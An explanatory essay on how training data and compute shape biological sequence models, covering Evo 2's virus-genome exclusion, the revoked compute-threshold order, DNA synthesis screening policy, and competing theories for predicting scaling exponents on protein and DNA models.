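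A model's training data can matter more than how long it trains. As a safety measure, Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model's perplexity on such genomes stayed high, and its mutation scores for human virus proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, even though its compute was more than 20 times the threshold.

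A compute threshold can be justified without much theory, because a developer knows the planned compute before training starts but cannot test a model's abilities until there is a model. The order required reports and did not forbid training, so an approximately correct threshold could have triggered closer inspection, even though it would have been a poor measure of danger.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Later federal policy on biological risk has focused more on the step where digital sequences are made into physical DNA. The administration's AI Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls this a key measure and notes that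 the plan would replace voluntary attestation with enforcement. The provision applies regardless of which model a customer has used and sets no limit on training.

A newer proposal, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argues that evaluators should test a biological model during the embargo before it becomes widely available, and should consider what it might gain from additional biological data. It cites Evo 2's data exclusions as evidence that the composition of a dataset shapes what a model can do. This approach fits the scaling evidence better than a compute threshold, but it is harder to enforce because outsiders often cannot inspect the data.

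### What to measure before training the large model

Each theory depends on something that a team could measure on small models in a new domain. The last column of the table shows what that measurement would have to be for each theory to fit the results from Cheng's next-token protein models, the best-measured case outside text, images and audio.

| Theory | Measurement on small models | Prediction | What the protein fit implies |
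|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | d, from distances between activations | α = 4/d or faster; a = 1/2, or d/(2d+4) with noise | d of about 11 |
| Spectrum, with feature learning | kernel eigenvalues, and the target's weight on each direction | α, β and a from σ and κ | eigenvalues falling as i^−1.11 |
| Skills | how often each skill helps to predict a token | α = q, β = q/(q+1), a = 1/(q+2) | β of 0.27, but the fit has 0.50 |
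| Universality | coefficients alone | a = 1/2, γ = 1/6 | a of 0.58 and γ of 0.21 |
| Sequence statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | decay of correlations (c) and of excess entropy (h) with distance | β = h/(2c) | h and c nearly equal |

The spectral measurement is easier for proteins and DNA than for text, because a protein model predicts only about 20 token probabilities at once and a DNA model four, while a text model predicts tens of thousands. The theory requires eigenvalues that fall as i^−1.55 for text, and if it is right, the protein spectrum should be clearly flatter.

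Skills are harder to count. Protein families, the groups of sequences that descend from a common ancestor, are a natural candidate for the quanta because databases record their sizes. But a network may well learn a family gradually, and the formula already misses the fitted β by a wide margin. The correlations that Cagnetta and colleagues use can be measured without a trained model, though their h cannot. The dimension is easy to estimate, but the estimate is hard to trust, although a value of 11 is at least within the range where the estimators work on artificial data.

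Assuming universality requires the least work, only a few runs to fix the coefficients, and the resulting error in allocation would do little harm. Starting from the best masked model at 10^21 operations, an exponent of a = 1/2 gives 12 billion parameters at 10^23, while the measured exponent gives 44 billion. By Cheng's additive fit, the two models' losses would differ by about 0.002 nats. The difference was also small when Cheng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using the same compute as their 10.7-billion-parameter model. Perplexity on unrelated proteins was 10.33 for the smaller model and 10.21 for the larger. The best size is therefore less of a concern for a forecaster than the level of the loss and the abilities that come with it.

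Some similar forecasts exist. Cheng and colleagues extended their law to a compute budget 17 times larger than any in their sweep and trained the model it recommended, which did well against ESM-2. This does not confirm the exponent, because the extrapolation stayed within one domain and the new model also had better data. Poli and colleagues found that scores on small artificial tasks, such as recalling or copying tokens, predicted which networks would have the lowest perplexity at a given compute. They checked this on text, and they compared networks rather than domains. Cagnetta's team predicted the data exponent of two text collections from the statistics of the text.

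No published study appears to have taken one of these measurements from small protein or DNA models, derived an exponent from it and then run a sweep to test it. Cheng's two objectives, masked and next-token training, would make a demanding first test. Both use the same sequences and type of network, so researchers would have to find a difference between the small masked and next-token models that predicts a gap of about 0.2 in a.
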